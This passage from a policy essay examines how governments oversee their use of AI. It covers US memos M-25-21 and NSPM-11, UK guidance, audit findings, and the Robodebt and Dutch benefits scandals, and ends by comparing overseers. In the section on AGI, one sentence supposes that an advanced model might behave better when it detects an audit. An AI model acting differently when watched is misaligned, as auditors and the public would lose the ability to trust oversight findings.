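5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. give people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public comment, where appropriate

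Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, short pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified. The officer can also waive any of the seven practices for a particular system if following that practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

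The definition of high-impact AI has a gap. Suppose a model summarizes a 200-page disability claim in one page, and a caseworker decides the claim from that page. The agency can argue that the caseworker's judgement, not the summary, was the principal basis for the decision. As summaries improve, caseworkers will open the full file less often, so the model could end up deciding most claims without ever counting as high-impact.

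US federal agencies mostly check their own AI. A reviewer who didn't help develop the system must comment on its impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. The agency's Chief AI Officer decides when to waive a safeguard but is also expected to promote AI, since the White House describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary, which should discourage the most careless waivers. But OMB and the agencies both work for the president, so reporting to OMB doesn't provide oversight from outside the executive branch.

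*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memo with its predecessor from the Biden administration. The earlier memo required agencies to tell the public about such systems in plain language and to let people opt out of AI that affected their rights. It also allowed waivers on narrower grounds. Langevin worries most about agencies' capacity. The Department of Homeland Security has an established system for reviewing its AI, while a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still working out its procedures. Some Chief AI Officers have trained staff, and others also hold an unrelated job.

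### Is the national security framework still in force?

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a separate framework for AI in national security systems, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. It banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to catalogue and monitor high-impact uses and to train the staff responsible for them.

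President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind it "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a classified annex and a new policy that was to follow M-25-21 as far as appropriate. No replacement policy appears to have been published by early December.

The new memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to meet these obligations and has no equivalent of the old framework's minimum practices. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, which makes it clear whom to blame,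 but they are also the people who want to use the AI.

### Britain's toolkit and transparency records

The UK relies more on guidance. The Government Digital Service published its AI Risk Management Toolkit on 8 September 2026 as a "starting point" for teams that build, buy or run AI. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. A catastrophe with a 4% chance of happening scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a trivial problem that is almost certain (5 × 1). Anyone who sorts risks by this score could therefore give both the same priority, although teams can add weights.

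The toolkit still lists a team in DSIT, the science department, among those that should receive departments' risk logs, although the government was already breaking DSIT up.

Transparency records are more useful to outsiders. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department publishes a description of an algorithmic tool, including what it does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. But the requirement is government policy rather than law, and a department that doesn't publish faces no penalty.

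| Rules | Who checks compliance | Who can overrule the checker |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | An internal reviewer, the Chief AI Officer and OMB | The agency's head can overrule the first two, and the president can overrule OMB |
| NSPM-11 | Commanders and agency heads | The president |
| UK toolkit | The project's own risk team | The department's managers |
| UK transparency records | The department, with reminders from the central digital team | Ministers |

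The missing piece in every row is Ord's third line of defence, an auditor outside the management chain.

### What the auditors have found

Independent auditors already examine governments' use of AI, although they don't approve systems in advance. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) is independent of ministers, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove its head. In March 2024 it reported that 32 of the 87 government bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, usually in one or two ways, and that 70% were piloting or planning it. A year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which takes up the NAO's work, found that the government had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025. It also warned that about 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date, and that such systems often held data too poor for AI to use well.

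The most recent findings from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concern the Pentagon, whose responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of 64 planned efforts, 29 were incomplete. The council where different parts of the department discuss these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That month the Pentagon also moved its AI office down a level, so the office's head now reports to the research and engineering chief instead of the deputy secretary. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation.

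An audit at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers evidence of how M-25-21 works in practice. The Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose its cases. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Four had no records of data-quality testing, even though the data warehouse that supplied them carries a warning not to rely on it for operational decisions. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that staff did check the data but hadn't prioritized documenting the checks.

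The IRS agreed to finish the assessments of its AI systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. The systems remained in use in the meantime, so the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI doesn't seem to have affected them.

Both audits mostly measured paperwork and staffing. For example, their figures don't show how many taxpayers a faulty model wrongly singled out, or whether filling the Pentagon's seven vacant posts would prevent accidents. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports that the institute, a UK research body, similarly concluded in May that the government can't yet tell whether its oversight of AI works. Her account should be treated with caution because she gives the report's title as *Measuring Up*, but the institute's Imogen Parker, in *Measuring up* (2026), describes its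 research that month as being about productivity, as does Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. The American audits have this gap whether or not the institute reported the same one in Britain.

Agencies can also refuse to cooperate. GAO spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled public data. Four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two didn't engage at all, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026). One of those two was Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the government's listed high-impact AI.

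GAO can't order anyone to follow its advice. OMB accepted one of the AI recommendations GAO made to it in an earlier report and rejected another.

### Robodebt: a sum that anyone could check

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to find people who had claimed too much in benefits by comparing the income they had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system divided the yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

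Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system mistakenly treats that average as her actual income in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and sends her a bill. To contest it, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Automation also removed most of the people who might have noticed. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, while the scheme at its peak started about 20,000 a week.

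Several checks existed:

- **Government lawyers.** In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. The proposal went to the cabinet without that warning.
- **The Ombudsman.** His office investigated and reported in April 2017. It criticised the scheme's fairness and communication but didn't challenge its legality. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the office.
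- **The Senate.** A committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme. The government carried on.
- **The tribunal.** From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. Decisions at that level weren't published. The government didn't appeal, which would have produced a public ruling, and went on using averaging against everyone else.

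Legal aid lawyers stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme by taking test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on income averaging and conceded that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. That was more than four years after the pilot began and almost five years after the warning from the government's own lawyers.

By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Two mothers told the royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

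### The Dutch benefits scandal: a score without a reason

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and recovered it if parents turned out not to qualify. Under its reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could therefore lead to a demand to repay thousands.

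From 2013, a risk model helped choose which applications officials examined. It learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score, which could be higher if the applicant didn't have Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the riskiest cases by hand, but the system didn't show them why a case had scored highly. The process involved a human, as M-25-21 would require, but officials lacked the information they needed to dispute a score.

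The checks failed here too. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament didn't learn of it until 2020. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for about 230 families in August 2017, but he couldn't compel it. The highest court for benefit cases, part of the Council of State, upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019 and later admitted that it had done so for too long.

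Outsiders exposed the scandal over several years. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, gathered evidence. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions after ministers gave incomplete answers, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began reporting the story in 2018. In July 2020, seven years after the risk model was introduced, the data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The harsh repayment rule, which dated from about 2005, lasted around 14 years.

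A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 and promised each of them at least €30,000.

### What carries over to AGI

Neither system was close to AGI. Robodebt did simple division. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only produced a score, and people wrote and applied the repayment rule that ruined families. M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it wouldn't cover Robodebt, and a US agency could run the same scheme today without any of the seven practices.

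The institutional failures do carry over, since they had little to do with the technology. In both countries, somebody inside the government identified the problem early but lacked the power to stop the scheme. Outside bodies relied on officials for information, their advice wasn't binding, and ministers liked the savings. A more capable system would make these failures harder to prevent, because its owners could ask it to write a persuasive defence of every decision it made.

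Other features of the two cases were unusually helpful to investigators. Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so one good test case could expose the error in hundreds of thousands of others. An advanced model may instead make rare, unpredictable errors. If it made one serious error in every 10,000 decisions, an auditor who sampled 1,000 at random would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A model might also behave better when it detected an audit, which simple software like Robodebt's could not do.

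The victims also knew they had been harmed, because Centrelink sent them letters that they could take to a lawyer. Someone wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's model may notice only that they keep missing flights. Most of the outsiders who exposed these two scandals would have no evidence to work from in a case like that.

Capable AI could also help the overseers. An auditor could have used a good model to recheck every Robodebt calculation in an afternoon instead of sampling a few, but would have needed the data, the model and a legal right to use both.

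### Which overseer is up to the job?

Six kinds of body could oversee a government's AI, and each has a different weakness.

| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National auditor | Broad legal rights, which agencies sometimes resist | Strong on management, limited on frontier models | Recommends | Often one to two years |
| Inspector general | Very good within one agency | Knows the agency, has few AI specialists | Recommends, and can refer crimes to prosecutors | Months to a year or more |
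| Court | Can order disclosure, but secrecy rules limit it | Depends on expert witnesses | Can stop a system | Days for an urgent order, years for a full case |
| Parliament | Can summon ministers, who may answer vaguely | Low, apart from a few members and staff | Can change the law or cut funding | Quick to ask questions, slow to act |
| Security-cleared committee | Secret material, often with the government's consent | Strong on intelligence, weak on AI | Mostly private pressure | Slow, and the government can delay publication |
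| Independent institute | Whatever law or agreement gives it | Potentially the best | Usually only publicity | Weeks, if it has access already |

Only the courts can both find a violation and stop it on their own authority, but they can't act until somebody sues. The Dutch case also shows that courts don't guarantee protection, since the highest court contributed to the problem for years.

Inspectors general are closest to the systems but have the least protection. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but didn't reinstate those who sued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer because it belongs to Congress. It plans to make AI oversight a priority from 2027 to 2032 and hire more specialists, but it has an acting head and has lost many of its own IT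 staff, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*.

Only the security-cleared committee and a few cleared auditors can oversee secret systems. The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, but ministers can withhold some of it, and the prime minister can require the committee to remove passages from its reports. In 2019 the committee finished a report on Russian interference that it couldn't publish until July 2020. A similar delay would be harder to accept for a report on an AI system, because the agency would probably be using a different model by the time the report came out.

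The best arrangement would combine several of these bodies. A national auditor has the legal standing and independence, and a testing institute has the people who can examine a model. Britain could lend AISI's testers to the NAO, which would direct their work and sign the findings, so the Cabinet Office wouldn't be in charge of examining its own AI. This would work less well in the United States, where CAISI has moved closer to the White House, and GAO would do better to hire its own testers. A security-cleared committee could receive the secret parts of the report.

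Somebody also needs the power to stop a system. Giving auditors that power would be risky because they make mistakes and are unelected. A milder rule would require the agency's head to suspend a high-impact system within a week of an adverse finding or explain in writing to a legislative committee why it should keep running. With such a rule in 2017, an Australian minister would have had to defend income averaging in person to a committee that could demand the legal advice. The safeguards proposed for a state-run AGI project would need support from the same kind of outside body.

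### Does outside oversight do more harm than good?

Officials have a serious case against such oversight. In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors pressed ahead. Delay also harms people, though they are hard to identify. Langevin describes REACH VET, a Veterans Affairs program that uses health records to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If a review held up such a program for six months, some veterans who might have received a call wouldn't get one.

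The other objection is that oversight could expose secrets. An audit of a target-recognition system would describe the conditions in which it fails, which an enemy would want to know. Each additional person with access could leak information, and hackers could target the auditor's files. Officials can also argue that elected leaders, not auditors, are supposed to decide how much risk a country takes in defending itself.

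There is little evidence, however, that oversight is what slows adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points to a shortage of skills, a cautious culture, slow procurement, funding and low public trust. Fear of auditors may well contribute to the cautious culture, but it doesn't explain the rest. At the IRS, one technology team suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects because it had lost half its staff, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026). GAO warned that the agency might run AI without enough people to oversee it.

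Low trust is partly a result of weak oversight. Langevin cites an October 2025 Pew survey in which 47% of Americans distrusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 44% trusted it. Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans, plans to test AI in deciding whether to approve certain treatments in advance. If patients come to believe that AI is being used to deny them care to save money, they will oppose later systems too, even good ones. The Dutch government is still paying for a system that was meant to prevent financial losses.

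Secrecy is a reason to limit who may inspect a government's AI systems and what they may publish, but it doesn't justify having no inspection at all. Governments already let outsiders with security clearances examine nuclear weapons plants and intelligence budgets. A public report can give the number of systems reviewed, waivers granted and serious faults found without describing any of them. Those totals would be more credible if the auditors compiled them instead of the agencies.

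Officials have a better case when they complain about the number of requirements. In July 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups, all in the executive branch. Yet GAO also found that OMB's guidance doesn't fully address eight of ten privacy problems that experts had identified, according to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance*. An agency could reasonably ask Congress to replace many of these requirements with a short list and one outside examiner with the right to see everything the list covers.
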